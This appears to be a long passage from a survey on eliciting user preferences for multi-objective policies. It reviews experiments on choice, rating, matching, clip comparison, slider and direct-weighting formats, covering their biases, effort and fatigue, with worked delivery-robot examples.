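Huber and colleagues could detect such biases because they assigned the preferences. In their first study, 80 MBA students imagined working for a company that sells ski trips. Bars on the screen showed how much the company valued five attributes, with weights of 36%, 28%, 16%, 11% and 9%. For about half the students these were cost, slope quality, the chance of excellent snow, travel time and night life, with either cost or slope quality as the top attribute. For the others, waiting time at the lift replaced cost. Each attribute had a low, a middle and a high level, evenly spaced in value. The students practised on seven choices and nine matching questions with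 feedback, and earned $10 plus about $5 depending on their accuracy. They then answered 18 questions in each of three formats, in random order:

- **Choice:** pick the best of three trips.
- **Rating:** score one trip from 1 to 9.
- **Matching:** pick the better of two trips without seeing its price, then state the price that would make the two equally good.

In some versions the students matched on another attribute, but always the one with the largest weight. Matching is close to the adjustment question in *QUIVER*, though it is not one of the five formats.

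Huber and colleagues pooled the students' answers and calculated which values would best explain them. They then compared the estimated and true values on two measures, the weight of the top attribute and the "low-end weight", which is the share of an attribute's value that comes from moving from the lowest level to the middle one. The true low-end weight in this study was 50% for every attribute. In a second study with 60 students, the values were unevenly spaced.

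| | Study | Choice of three | Rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the top attribute's weight | First | −7% | −9% | +46% |
| | Second | −9% | −21% | +23% |
| Error in the low-end weight | First | +39% | +18% | +6% |
| | Second | +30% | +21% | −5% |
| Seconds per answer | First | 19 | 11 | 26 |
| | Second | 48 | 20 | 53 |
| Rated ease, out of 100 | First | 58 | 49 | 39 |
| | Second | 50 | 47 | 37 |
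| Rated confidence, out of 100 | First | 63 | 57 | 43 |
| | Second | 59 | 51 | 51 |

The errors are relative to the true values, so matching raised the top attribute's weight from a true 36% to about 53% in the first study. Huber and colleagues think people probably start from the price they can see and don't move far enough from it. They therefore accept a small discount as enough to make up for worse snow, which implies that money matters a great deal to them. Matching measured the other attributes' relative weights very well.

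People gave too much weight to avoiding the lowest level of an attribute, both in choices and in ratings. In the first study, the step from the lowest level to the middle one accounted for about 70% of an attribute's value in choices and 59% in ratings, instead of 50%. People may judge each trip against a middling one and react more strongly to shortfalls than to gains. When choosing, they may also rule out any trip with the lowest level of an attribute before looking at its strengths. Simulations with random errors didn't reproduce the pattern, so it was probably not just noise.

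Both formats also made the three most important attributes look too similar. Where the true weights of two of them differed by 20 percentage points, the answers implied a difference of about 14 points in the first study and 11 in the second. This surprised Huber and colleagues, since earlier research had found that people overweight the most prominent attribute when choosing. They suggest that the bars, which stayed on the screen throughout, may have encouraged students to consider several attributes. A user without such a display might consider fewer.

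In the second study, some attributes had increasing returns, with an average low-end weight of 29%, and others had decreasing returns, with an average of 72%. Matching tracked this difference accurately, but the ratings implied nearly the same curve in both cases. Ratings can in principle reveal that a utility function is curved, but a system could have learned very little from these students' ratings about which way it curved.

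Ratings were still the fastest format, although each rating covers only one trip. In the first study, the pairwise choice that opened each matching question took 12 seconds, compared with 11 for a rating. This is consistent with the Mechanical Turk tasks described earlier.

Huber and colleagues pooled the answers, so their results are of little use for judging how noisy any one student was. They did find errors that asking more questions would not remove. Swapping or replacing the labels of the top attributes made almost no difference, which suggests that the students were applying the company's values rather than their own.

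### The same errors with a delivery robot

Suppose a user with w = 0.75 is choosing among the delivery robot's four policies. Their utility is 0.75 for A, an extreme policy with a speed of 1 and a safety of 0, and 0.725 for B, a compromise, so they should get A. If they give the first half of each scale 70% of its value, as the students did in choices, B seems worth 0.83 and they choose it. With this bias, the system would give B to every user with a w between 0.71 and 0.85, even though they would be better off with A. With the smaller bias found in ratings, the range would end at 0.78.

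This assumes that a bias found with three ski trips applies to two robot policies, which nobody has shown. It also treats the bias as a mistake. That was correct for the ski trips, because the company's values were on the screen, but a robot's owner who strongly dislikes a safety score of 0 may care more about the low end of the scale.

For matching, the direction of the bias depends on which objective the user adjusts. The 46% error in the first study roughly doubled the ratio of the top attribute's weight to the others combined. If the same happened to a user with w = 0.45 who adjusts speed, the system would infer a w of about 0.62 and pick B instead of C. Having the user adjust safety as often as speed would cancel the error, provided the bias is equally strong in both directions. *QUIVER*'s simulated users make random errors but have no such bias, so the simulations probably overstate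 how well adjustment questions work.

### Instructions that give the answer away

More recent experiments have tested formats that let users express more than a preference between options. Chen and colleagues asked 21 Mechanical Turk workers to choose magazine covers from AI-generated pictures of Albert Einstein or Barack Obama. The pictures traded realism against vivid colour. The cover was meant to be realistic for a history journal, colourful for a teenagers' magazine, and a balance of the two for a third kind of magazine. Workers used pairwise comparison, full ranking, a ranking of the top three, and Chen and colleagues' own format of targets and limits. They then rated each format from 1 to 5.

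| | Pairwise comparison | Full ranking | Top three | Targets and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | 2.75 | 2.25 | 3.00 | 3.75 |
| Lets me express my preferences | 3.20 | 2.58 | 3.58 | 4.25 |
| Trust in the result | 3.83 | 3.50 | 4.00 | 4.50 |

By the second round, targets and limits had led to better pictures than pairwise comparison and full ranking (p = 0.05 for both), but their lead over the top-three format was not significant (p = 0.07). The comparison was unfair, however, because the system filled in the first targets and limits using the researchers' guess from the task description, and workers could adjust several of them before the first round ended. The other formats started without this information. Part of the early lead came from the task description rather than the workers' answers.

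Full ranking took the least effort here but was also trusted least, whereas Zintgraf and colleagues' workers found ranking slightly more tiring but liked it best. The interfaces may explain the difference. In the job study, workers built up one list and could see their earlier choices. In the magazine study, they typed the numbers of the pictures in order. Results for ranking in one interface may not apply to another.

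Chen and colleagues also asked one expert to plan radiotherapy for three past patients, with six objectives and 30 minutes. They scored each plan relative to the one doctors had approved, which was set at 1. The expert averaged 1.11 with targets and limits, 0.82 with full ranking and 0.80 with each of the other two formats. The gap is large, but experts in this field already think in dose limits and can enter them directly, while someone choosing a delivery robot for the first time may have no such numbers in mind.

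*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) describes a similar experiment with 36 participants who learned to calculate the value of mushrooms from given reward functions. One group of 12 only chose between pairs of mushrooms. A second group also compared the mushrooms on each feature, such as size or smell. A third group did both and described in words which features mattered. The third group's answers produced the most accurate reward models, especially when few features mattered. However, participants could see which features mattered from the reward functions they were given, while real users would have to know this already.

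The findings on effort are also hard to interpret. The second group took significantly longer than the first, but the third group, which had the most to do, did not. Each group had 12 different people, so these results probably reflect differences between the people as much as between the formats.

### Other recent tests

Ten reinforcement-learning experts compared clips of robot behaviour in the user study from *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time when comparing groups of clips than when comparing pairs, and the trained policies had an average reward of 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs. Groups produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions. If the formats were equally good, one or the other would still win at least seven of ten sessions about a third of the time, so the evidence that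 groups produce better policies is weaker than the averages suggest.

Assigned preferences also help researchers compare ways of choosing questions within a single format. In *CRED* (2026), 25 participants answered six pairwise questions per task about robot paths. Because their instructions defined the true reward, the researchers could measure how closely the reward learned from each method's questions matched it. The same design would suit *Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning* (2026), which adds the question "which objective to improve?" before each comparison. Its experiments use simulated users to measure the utility gained per query, but measuring how much effort the extra question takes would require human participants.

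Speed is easier to study because it doesn't require a known utility function. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compared six interfaces and found that people decided faster when comparing options than when rating them. Ratings also required significantly more rounds, perhaps because each covers only one option. Pairs and lists needed similar numbers of rounds. Pairs were faster in total when there were more options, but dividing the time by the number of options seen removed most of that advantage, and the remaining difference wasn't significant.

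## Trials in which people judge an agent's behaviour

In the previous experiments, participants could read the attributes of each job offer or ski trip, such as salary or travel time. Someone judging a clip has to watch it and then work out how well the agent did on each objective. In most trials with clips, researchers also use the answers to train a reward function while the agent is still learning, rather than to choose a policy. Their findings on time and effort are still relevant here because clips are the main alternative to value vectors for showing users what a policy does.

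### What a clip shows and hides

Users can easily see speed in a clip, but they can mostly judge safety only when something nearly goes wrong. Suppose the delivery robot has a near miss in one run out of ten under a safer policy and in one out of five under a riskier policy. A user who watches one random run of each sees no near miss at all 72% of the time. The clips make the safer policy look safer 18% of the time and riskier 8% of the time. With the value vectors, the user could have ranked the two policies correctly right away.

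Clips also show things that the objectives leave out. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of clips, with each clip's total reward displayed above it as a tiebreaker. In the kind of comparison the paper illustrates, most people preferred the clip with the lower reward, because behaviour that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect. If the objectives are complete, appearances misled these people. But someone who shares a corridor with a robot may care whether it is clumsy, in which case an objective is missing. A utility model that uses only value vectors treats both cases as noise.

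One remedy is to ask about each criterion separately. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), annotators watch two robot videos side by side and say which is better on each criterion, or that the two are equal. For open-ended tasks, they first write their own criteria. Each label takes less time because one viewing produces several. But for the delivery robot, the extra labels would add little information about w. A user who answers that A is faster and B is safer only repeats what is already in the value vectors. The labels would be more useful for checking whether the clips give the right impression, or for discovering a missing objective.

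### A thumbs-up against a choice between two clips

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, tested the belief that comparisons are easy. They recruited 150 online workers and kept data from 144 after discarding partial and duplicate entries. Half taught a simulated lunar lander to land upright between two flags, and half worked on one-word captions for photographs. Each participant answered five questions in each of four formats, and the researchers balanced the format order across participants.

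| Name in the study | Lunar lander | Image captions |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | Fly the lander with the keyboard | Type a caption |
| Categorizing | Give one clip a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Give one caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
| Sorting | Pick the better of two clips | Pick the better of two captions |
| Evaluating | Mark the best part of a clip | Mark the parts of the image that justify a caption |

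Categorizing is an absolute rating with two grades, and sorting is a pairwise comparison. "Evaluating" here means that the participant picks out a part of the clip or image without scoring it.

During each question, participants also had to press a key whenever a coloured circle turned pink. A slow reaction suggests that the main task takes up more of the person's working memory. Koppol and colleagues recorded the time per answer, asked for a confidence rating after each one, and asked about mental effort and usability after each set of five. The table shows how pairwise comparison differed from the thumbs rating.

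| Measure | Lunar lander | Image captions |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | Longer | No significant difference |
| Rated mental effort | Higher | No significant difference |
| Reaction to the circle | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Confidence in each answer | Lower | Lower |
| Rated as needlessly complex | No significant difference | More often |
| Frustration and ease of use | No significant difference | No significant difference |
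| Participants' overall ranking | Above thumbs | Below thumbs |

The lander results contradict the usual argument for comparisons, which *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* traces to a 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues. Comparisons were slower only when people judged clips, which take several seconds each to watch, and not when they judged one-word captions, which take almost no time to read. People therefore probably spent the extra time watching the second clip rather than deciding between the two.

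Other features of the lander task favoured the thumbs rating. Half of the landings were successes and half were failures, so a participant could usually grade a clip by checking whether the lander had landed properly. If the researchers paired the clips at random, about half the pairs would have contained two successes or two failures, which are harder to choose between. On a Pareto front, no policy is simply a failure, so the user has to decide what deserves a thumbs-up. The thumbs rating was also the simplest possible, and a score from 1 to 10 might take more effort.

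Lower confidence can be an appropriate response to two similar landings and need not mean lower accuracy, which Koppol and colleagues do not report. In the lander task, participants ranked comparisons above thumbs ratings overall, although comparisons had felt harder.

Self-reported and measured load also disagreed. In the caption task, participants said that marking parts of the image took the most mental effort, yet they reacted to the circle fastest while doing it. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people spent longer on demanding questions, which gave them more chances to respond to the circle. If so, the reaction test underestimates the load of slow formats, which would include comparing two clips. But people may also report high effort for a question that is merely long. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so its only evidence that comparing clips is mentally harder is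 what participants reported.

### Half an hour with each format

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), 20 people spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips. They did the two tasks in random order, with a 10-minute break between them. Each clip lasted one or two seconds and showed a simulated robot (Cheetah, Swimmer or Hopper).

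Participants gave 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. Because a comparison covers two clips, they judged more clips per minute by comparing (about 17) than by rating (14). With Cheetah, though, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, so rating covered more clips per minute. White and colleagues attribute this mainly to pairs that looked almost identical.

Combining these speeds with the earlier calculation for nearly equal policies gives the information per minute from each format. Thumbs ratings give more than comparisons if their noise is below 0.90σ with two policies, 1.10σ with four or 1.27σ with many, where σ is again the noise behind a comparison. These thresholds favour ratings because they rely on the earlier assumptions about the user's standard for a thumbs-up. White and colleagues did not measure either kind of noise.

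White and colleagues found that for Cheetah and Swimmer, agents that learned from ratings did about as well as or better than agents that learned from comparisons. Ratings also did better among the three most successful participants in each task, but this is weak evidence because they chose those participants by their results. In an earlier test, one of the researchers rated Cheetah clips on scales with two to eight grades, and scales with three to seven worked better than those with two or eight. The main trial used only two grades, so it may understate how well agents can learn from ratings.

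In the questionnaires, participants said comparisons were more demanding and more discouraging than ratings, and that they felt more successful with ratings. But they liked the two formats equally, and one person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging. In the lander task and the job-offer trial, too, the format that felt easier was not the one people liked best.

### What changed when experts compared groups

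In the user study in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ten reinforcement-learning experts gave feedback on clips of the Hopper robot. They were told to prioritize movement to the right and to consider height only when two clips were roughly tied on movement. After 30 minutes of training, each expert used one tool for seven three-minute rounds, then the other tool for seven more. After each round, the system retrained the agent for about two minutes and produced new clips.

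The experts gave 86.7% more preferences with the group tool than with the pairwise tool, and nine of the ten contributed to this increase. These preferences are implied pairs, so an answer about two groups of four clips counts as four preferences. If the larger group contained four clips on average, the experts gave fewer than half as many answers with the group tool as with the pairwise tool.

About 10.8% of the preferences from the group tool were wrong, compared with 12.8% from the pairwise tool. Kompatscher and colleagues see this as support for their simulation, in which averaging over a group cancelled some of the errors in judging single clips. But the experts could also choose groups that were easy to tell apart and remove clips that didn't fit, so their questions may have been easier. One mistaken answer also produces several wrong pairs, so both the error rate and the number of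 pairs are less precise than they look.

The group tool had a higher average reward and produced the four best agents overall. Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim that these results are statistically significant.

The group tool differed from the pairwise tool in at least three ways:

- **Grouping:** an expert could judge several clips with one answer.
- **Overview:** a circular chart arranged all the clips by similarity and marked past and suggested comparisons.
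- **Free choice:** experts could pick their own groups and move clips between them.

The trial changed all three together, so we can't tell which one helped. Only the simulation tested them separately, and in it grouping alone did worse than pairwise comparison when both supplied the same number of pairs. The interviews also suggest that grouping wasn't what helped. When experts explained why they found the tool efficient, they mentioned the "global overview" and control over what they compared. Nine of the ten said they had more control, and all ten praised the information the tool gave them. But free choice can explain only part of the difference, because the experts were told to follow the system's suggestions two-thirds of the time and found only about a third of their comparisons themselves.

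A fairer test would give the pairwise tool the same chart and let users choose the next pair. If most of the advantage remained, a designer could keep the simpler question. This would matter more for the 75 traffic settings in Amsterdam than for the delivery robot, whose four policies fit on one screen.

The experts rated the pairwise tool easier to use than the groupwise tool, and one expert complained that comparing groups took several rounds to get used to. The expert who trained the best agent in the study called the pairwise tool quick and less mentally demanding. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend the groupwise tool for well-trained, attentive users and for sets of fewer than 200 clips.

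### A slider against a choice

The researchers set the goals in the trials above, but Wilde and colleagues let participants express their own preferences about a robot that serves drinks. The videos of the robot differed in the drink, the robot's speed, the height of its path, the orientation of a pan, and whether the drink passed over the pan or behind it. Participants wrote down their preference on each factor beforehand to help them answer consistently. This trial is the closest of these to choosing among multi-objective policies because participants had several factors to trade off.

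Participants answered each set of ten questions either by moving a slider with 21 positions or by choosing one of the two videos or "about equal". The first study had 18 participants and compared the formats on random questions. The second had 14 and compared them on questions the system selected for information gain. After each set, participants watched the video that the system now estimated was best for them and rated it from 1 to 5.

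| | Random questions: slider | Random questions: choice | Informative questions: slider | Informative questions: choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction score | −36.2 | −51.2 | −28.8 | −46.0 |
| Rating of the final video | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Ease | 3.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Expressiveness | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The prediction score is the logarithm of the probability that the system assigned to ten further slider answers, so higher is better. The slider scored higher in both studies (p < 0.001). If the logarithms are natural, the system assigned each of those answers a probability 4.5 to 5.6 times as high after learning from the slider. However, even the best scores are only slightly better than −30.4, which is what a system would score if it assigned equal probability to all 21 slider positions. Wilde and colleagues suspect that their model of the user is inaccurate.

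The slider's lead may also come partly from the test. All ten test questions used a slider, and a system trained on slider answers can learn how far each user tends to push it, while choices reveal much less about this habit. Wilde and colleagues repeated the analysis with three slider questions and three choice questions, and training on slider answers still gave better results (p < 0.05). However, knowing the habit still helped on half of those questions. A test with only choice questions would show whether the slider's lead depends on it.

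Their own simulations give another reason for doubt. They estimated the noise in slider answers at 0.35 from a pilot with three people. When they simulated users with a similar noise of 0.3, the two formats had almost the same prediction score. Something the simulated users lacked probably widened the gap between the formats with real people.

The rating of the final video is more relevant to choosing a policy, and it did not differ significantly between the formats. Wilde and colleagues think ten questions were enough to find a good path with either format. Choosing better questions seemed to help more than changing the format. In the first study, informative slider questions led to an average rating of 4.2, compared with 3.6 for random ones (p ≈ 0.05).

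In both studies, participants found choices easier than the slider (p < 0.01). They did not find the slider significantly more expressive, although it lets them give more information. Wilde and colleagues do not report how long answers took, so the slider's efficiency per minute is unknown.

### Effort per question and fatigue over a session

Effort is how hard a user has to work to answer a question. Fatigue is how that effort, or the quality of the answers, changes over the session. Trials in this field usually measure effort with a questionnaire at the end, commonly the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. One score at the end can't distinguish a format that is moderately tiring throughout from one that starts easy and becomes exhausting.

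| Trial | Amount of work with one format | What it measured | Change over time, by format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koppol and colleagues | 5 questions | Reaction times, answer times, ratings of effort and usability | Not reported |
| White and colleagues | 30 minutes | Number of answers, questionnaire | Not reported |
| Kompatscher and colleagues | 21 minutes | Preferences, errors, questionnaire, interview | Not reported |
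| Wilde and colleagues | Sets of 10 questions | Ratings of ease and expressiveness | Not reported |

All four trials therefore provide evidence about effort but not fatigue. White and colleagues name attention span and fatigue as open problems for ratings. Kompatscher and colleagues could have looked for fatigue by comparing error rates across their seven rounds.

*Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Cui, Koppol and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that learn from people, found no common measure of effort across formats. Time captures only part of the effort, and self-reported workload varies greatly from person to person. The survey also found no study that directly tested whether differences in workload or usability affect what the system learns.

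Some researchers instead assume how much effort each query format takes. Chen and colleagues counted a pairwise comparison as one unit of effort and a ranking of k items as k units. In their magazine-cover trial, a partial ranking took 16.7 seconds on average and a full ranking took 11.5, with standard deviations of 12 to 14 seconds, an order that counting items would not have predicted.

Workload can also vary within a format. In *CRED*, participants' median NASA-TLX scores were 1.83, 2.33 and 2.67 under three ways of choosing pairwise questions. If a trial changes both the format and the way the system picks questions, its results can't show whether the format caused a difference in workload. Kharyal and colleagues also collected NASA-TLX scores, but only for ratings.

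Among recent trials, *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* comes closest to measuring how fatigue differs by query format. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of an assistive robot and gave feedback in three formats, in varied order. They took an average of 4 minutes 10 seconds to fill in a questionnaire about the settings they wanted, and 6 minutes 16 seconds to give free comments by speech or text. Shankar and colleagues stopped the pairwise comparisons at 30 minutes, and participants rated them worse than free comments on all six parts of the NASA-TLX workload scale.

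One participant who did the comparisons just before the free comments was still so tired that they rated the comments as much more effortful and frustrating than others did. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for free comments than for the questionnaire, but lower when this person was excluded. Fatigue from one format can therefore affect ratings of the next, and in a trial of ten people, one such case can change which format has the higher average.

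But this trial is better evidence about asking every possible pair than about pairwise comparison in general. Each comparison took about 44 seconds, so ten well-chosen ones would have taken about seven minutes, only slightly longer than the free comments. Shankar and colleagues argue that even well-chosen comparisons demand too much of these users, but they did not test this. The time limit also makes it impossible to tell when participants would have given up on their own. Because the comparisons were incomplete, the researchers couldn't check whether the extra effort would have produced a better robot.

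The length of runs of identical labels offers a way to track annotators' fatigue as it develops. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled text in successive batches. Their average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth or seventh. For two of the three, runs of five or more became more common from the fifth batch on, when agreement between annotators also fell most steeply. The study covers one format and three people, so it can't show which format tires people faster.

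The same check would work well for pairwise questions. If the system randomly decides which clip goes on the left, an attentive user's "left" and "right" answers should come in runs that average two. Longer runs suggest the user has stopped paying attention to the clips. With rankings, the system can shuffle the starting order and count how often the user leaves it unchanged. Ratings have no fixed baseline, because a long run of "good" may mean the clips were good.

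## Experiments on stating weights directly

A user can state weights without watching any clips, which avoids most of the effort measured in the video trials, but they have to turn a loose sense of what matters into numbers. Decision analysts, who help people and organisations structure difficult choices, have designed questions for this since the 1970s. Their experiments deal with jobs, apartments and nuclear waste sites rather than learned policies, but a system could ask the owner of a delivery robot the same questions.

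### Four ways to ask for a weight

The table shows how the robot's user with w = 0.55 would answer each question if they made no errors beyond rounding.

| Method | Question | Answer | Resulting w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance scores | "The less important objective gets 10 points. How many does the other deserve?" | Safety 10, speed 12 | 12/22 = 0.545 |
| Sharing 100 points | "Divide 100 points between speed and safety." | Speed 55, safety 45 | 0.55 |
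| Swing weighting | "Imagine a robot with speed 0 and safety 0. Which would you raise to 1 first? That change gets 100 points. How many does the other change deserve?" | Speed 100, safety 82 | 100/182 = 0.549 |
| Matching | "Policy B has speed 0.8 and safety 0.5. How much speed would you give up to raise safety to 0.8?" | 0.245 | 0.3/(0.3 + 0.245) = 0.55 |

Only matching queries are about specific amounts of both objectives, so the system can repeat them at other points on the scales to check whether the exchange rate stays the same. But a single matching answer gives the right weight only if the system already knows how value rises along each scale. Swing weighting uses only the two ends of each scale, so curvature between them doesn't distort the weight.

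For the 11 traffic objectives in Amsterdam, swing weighting would require 11 scores, and matching would require at least 10 answers. Methods that compare every pair of objectives would require 55 comparisons.

### "Twice as important" needs a range

Suppose a user says that safety matters twice as much as speed. With both objectives on a scale from 0 to 1, this means w = 1/3, and the system picks C. Now an engineer decides to report safety from 0 to 100. The robots and the user's wishes stay the same, but if the system applies the same weights to the new numbers, it calculates

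u = 1/3 × speed + 2/3 × safety

One point of safety is now a hundredth of what it was, so the full safety scale counts 200 times as much as the full speed scale. This is equivalent to w = 1/201 on the original scales, and the system picks D. Expressing the user's real preference on the new scales would require weights of 0.98 for speed and 0.02 for safety, which looks like the opposite of what the user said.

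Rescaling every objective to run from 0 to 1 prevents this particular accident. It doesn't settle which levels count as 0 and 1, and those often depend on the policies available. The correct swing weight for an objective is proportional to

value of one unit × distance from worst to best

Suppose the manufacturer withdraws policy A. The remaining policies have speeds from 0 to 0.8 and safety scores from 0.5 to 1. For the user with w = 0.55, the full range of speed is now worth 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44 and the full range of safety is worth 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225, so they should give speed 66 points out of 100 instead of 55, although their tastes haven't changed. If they repeat 55 and 45, the system divides each number by that objective's new range, infers w = 0.43 and picks C instead of B. Even a user who adjusts halfway, to 61 and 39, still gets C.

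In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found that people adjust their weights too little when an attribute's range changes. In one method, participants directly stated how many times as important one attribute was as another. In the other, researchers used regression to find the weights that best explained each person's judgements. The adjustment fell short of what the theory requires with both methods, though by less with regression. Letting people rely on an intuitive range didn't produce better weights either.

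*On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) summarises a 1995 experiment by Fischer, which found that directly stated weights were insensitive to the range, while swing weighting and matching reflected it better. This is the best evidence here that swing wording helps. Displaying the range may help less. In their own experiment, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen compared five methods. For one of them, they showed the ranges to only some participants, and the weights did not differ between the two groups. But everyone saw the ranges in the other four methods, so the participants without the display may have remembered them.

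### How well the methods agree

That experiment had 407 participants, mostly students. Each described three jobs or careers they were considering, chose two to five attributes such as salary, and weighted them using five methods in random order. Four methods were similar to those in the robot table, except that the direct question allowed any numbers instead of requiring exactly 100 points. The fifth was the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), in which a person compares two attributes at a time using phrases such as "strongly more important". AHP then converts each phrase into a ratio.

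The table shows the average ratio between the two most important attributes for 97 participants who used the standard AHP scale. The last two columns apply that ratio to the delivery robot, with speed as the more important objective.

| Method | Average ratio | Resulting w | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct numbers | 1.45 | 0.59 | B |
| Importance scores starting at 10 | 1.56 | 0.61 | B |
| Swing weighting | 1.45 | 0.59 | B |
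| Matching | 1.36 | 0.58 | B |
| AHP | 3.76 | 0.79 | A |

The AHP result comes largely from its conversion table. On the standard scale, "strongly more important" means a ratio of 5, which would give the robot's user w = 0.83 and policy A. On an alternative scale that Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also tested, the phrase means 2.33, which gives w = 0.70 and policy B. People used the phrases about equally often on both scales (22% and 18% of answers for "strongly more important"). If they were thinking in ratios, they should have changed phrases when the ratios changed, so they were probably responding to the words.

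Numbers that participants type themselves aren't necessarily more meaningful. In swing weighting, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten, and 44% did so when scoring importance from 10 upwards. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suggest that participants may be doing little more than ranking the attributes. Someone might give two attributes 100 and 80, then give a third 50, so the gap between the largest and smallest weights grows as the list gets longer.

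Their data allow a rough check, because they also calculated weights from each participant's ranking of the attributes alone. The attribute in place i out of n gets

weight = (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n) / n

These weights picked the same top job as each of the four numerical methods for 76% to 78% of participants, while the numerical methods agreed with each other 80% to 86% of the time. The numbers therefore added only a little information beyond the order. They would still matter for a choice as fine as the robot's, because the formula always gives two objectives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A user with w = 0.55 would get A, worth 0.55 to them, instead of B, worth 0.665.

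All five methods put the same job first for 69% of participants and gave the same complete order for 56%. This agreement may not carry over to policies on a Pareto front, because a job that is better on nearly everything wins under almost any weights, and a Pareto front contains no such option. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency, which can't be separated out because nobody used the same method twice.

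An earlier paper, Schoemaker and Waid's *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights* (1982), found a similar pattern when it compared five approaches on a task with four attributes. According to Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, the approaches produced different weights but similar rankings of the options, and directly stated weights were closer together than those from the other approaches.

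Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991), in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, found larger conflicts when 200 people weighted attributes of possible nuclear waste sites in the United States. They compared ratios of importance, swing weights, matching and "pricing out", in which people put a monetary value on an improvement. Matching was the least consistent internally. Pricing out produced weights that differed most from those of the other methods but were closest to the weights of managers at the Department of Energy, which the researchers used as an outside standard. Ratios and swing weights were consistent and gave fairly similar results, but these fit the managers' weights poorly. That standard is questionable because a participant may value safety or cost differently from a manager.

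Matching also confused some of Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's participants. Of the 373, 35 gave an answer implying that an attribute had no value, for example that the highest salary was no better than the lowest. Another 36 were perfectly consistent only because they treated every attribute as equally important. Matching requires people to imagine intermediate levels of attributes like job security, which may have been harder than adjusting a robot's speed.

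### Splitting an objective into parts

A designer might divide the robot's safety objective into avoiding people and avoiding damage to parcels. If the two parts cover exactly what safety covered, their weights should add up to the old weight. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested this by describing three objectives with three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. The bias appeared with several methods, though it was somewhat smaller when researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options.

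Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose that people start by sharing the weight equally and then don't move far enough towards what they really want. A simple version of this idea is

stated weight = (1 − λ) × equal share + λ × true weight

where λ is how far the person moves, from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.5, the robot's user states a weight of 0.525 for speed when there are two objectives, and gets B. After the split there are three, the equal share falls to 1/3, and the stated weight for speed falls to 0.44. The system now picks C, although nothing has changed except the wording of the list.

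The same model could be used to correct the stated weights. If the user answers both versions of the list, the difference between the two weights for speed is (1 − λ)/6. A difference of 0.083 gives λ = 0.5, and the system can then recover the true weight of 0.55. Noisy answers would make this correction unreliable, because an error of 0.02 in the difference shifts λ by 0.12. It is probably more reliable to have the user divide points between speed and safety first, then divide the safety points among its parts. The starting point for speed then stays at one half, however many parts safety has.

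Range neglect and splitting bias were both weaker when researchers inferred weights from judgements of whole options. This favours comparisons, rankings and ratings of policies over direct statements of weights, at least for avoiding these two errors.

### When choice and matching give different answers

The prominence effect is another problem, and it also affects questions about whole policies. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) showed that people give the most prominent attribute more weight when choosing between two options than when adjusting one to match the other in value.

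Suppose safety is the prominent objective for a robot's owner. Policy D has speed 0 and safety 1, and the system asks what speed would make a policy with safety 0.8 equally good. The owner says 0.37, which implies w = 0.35. Policy C has safety 0.8 and speed 0.5, so this answer implies that C is better than D. But when the system shows the owner both policies and asks which is better, the owner picks D because it is safer, which is the choice someone with w = 0.25 would make.

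If the owner's choices and matching answers consistently imply different weights, asking more questions won't reconcile them. A system that assumes a single w will treat the gap as noise and settle on a value in between, perhaps 0.30. It will also become steadily more confident in that value, even though it fits neither set of answers.

Preferences also differ across other response formats. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports experiments in which people expressed preferences between pairs of options with two attributes, such as price and quality. They favoured the option that was better on the more important attribute most often when choosing or judging how strongly they preferred one option, less often when using rating scales, and least often when matching or stating monetary values.

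This matters for a system that chooses its query format based on speed or noise. The slider that Wilde and colleagues tested measures strength of preference, so it should produce about the same tradeoff as a choice. Switching from comparisons to ratings could lead to a different policy even with unlimited answers, though the size and direction of the difference may vary. Huber and colleagues found the opposite effect when students expressed a company's values, but those students always adjusted the most important attribute, which probably biased their answers towards it.

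### Which answer to believe

Researchers disagree about what causes the gap, and the explanation affects which answer looks more trustworthy. The experiments on price and quality support the view that people reason in whatever way suits the form of the answer. People can choose an option simply because "it's safer", but they have to consider amounts when matching because they must give a number. If this is right, matching comes closer to the tradeoff a careful person would make.

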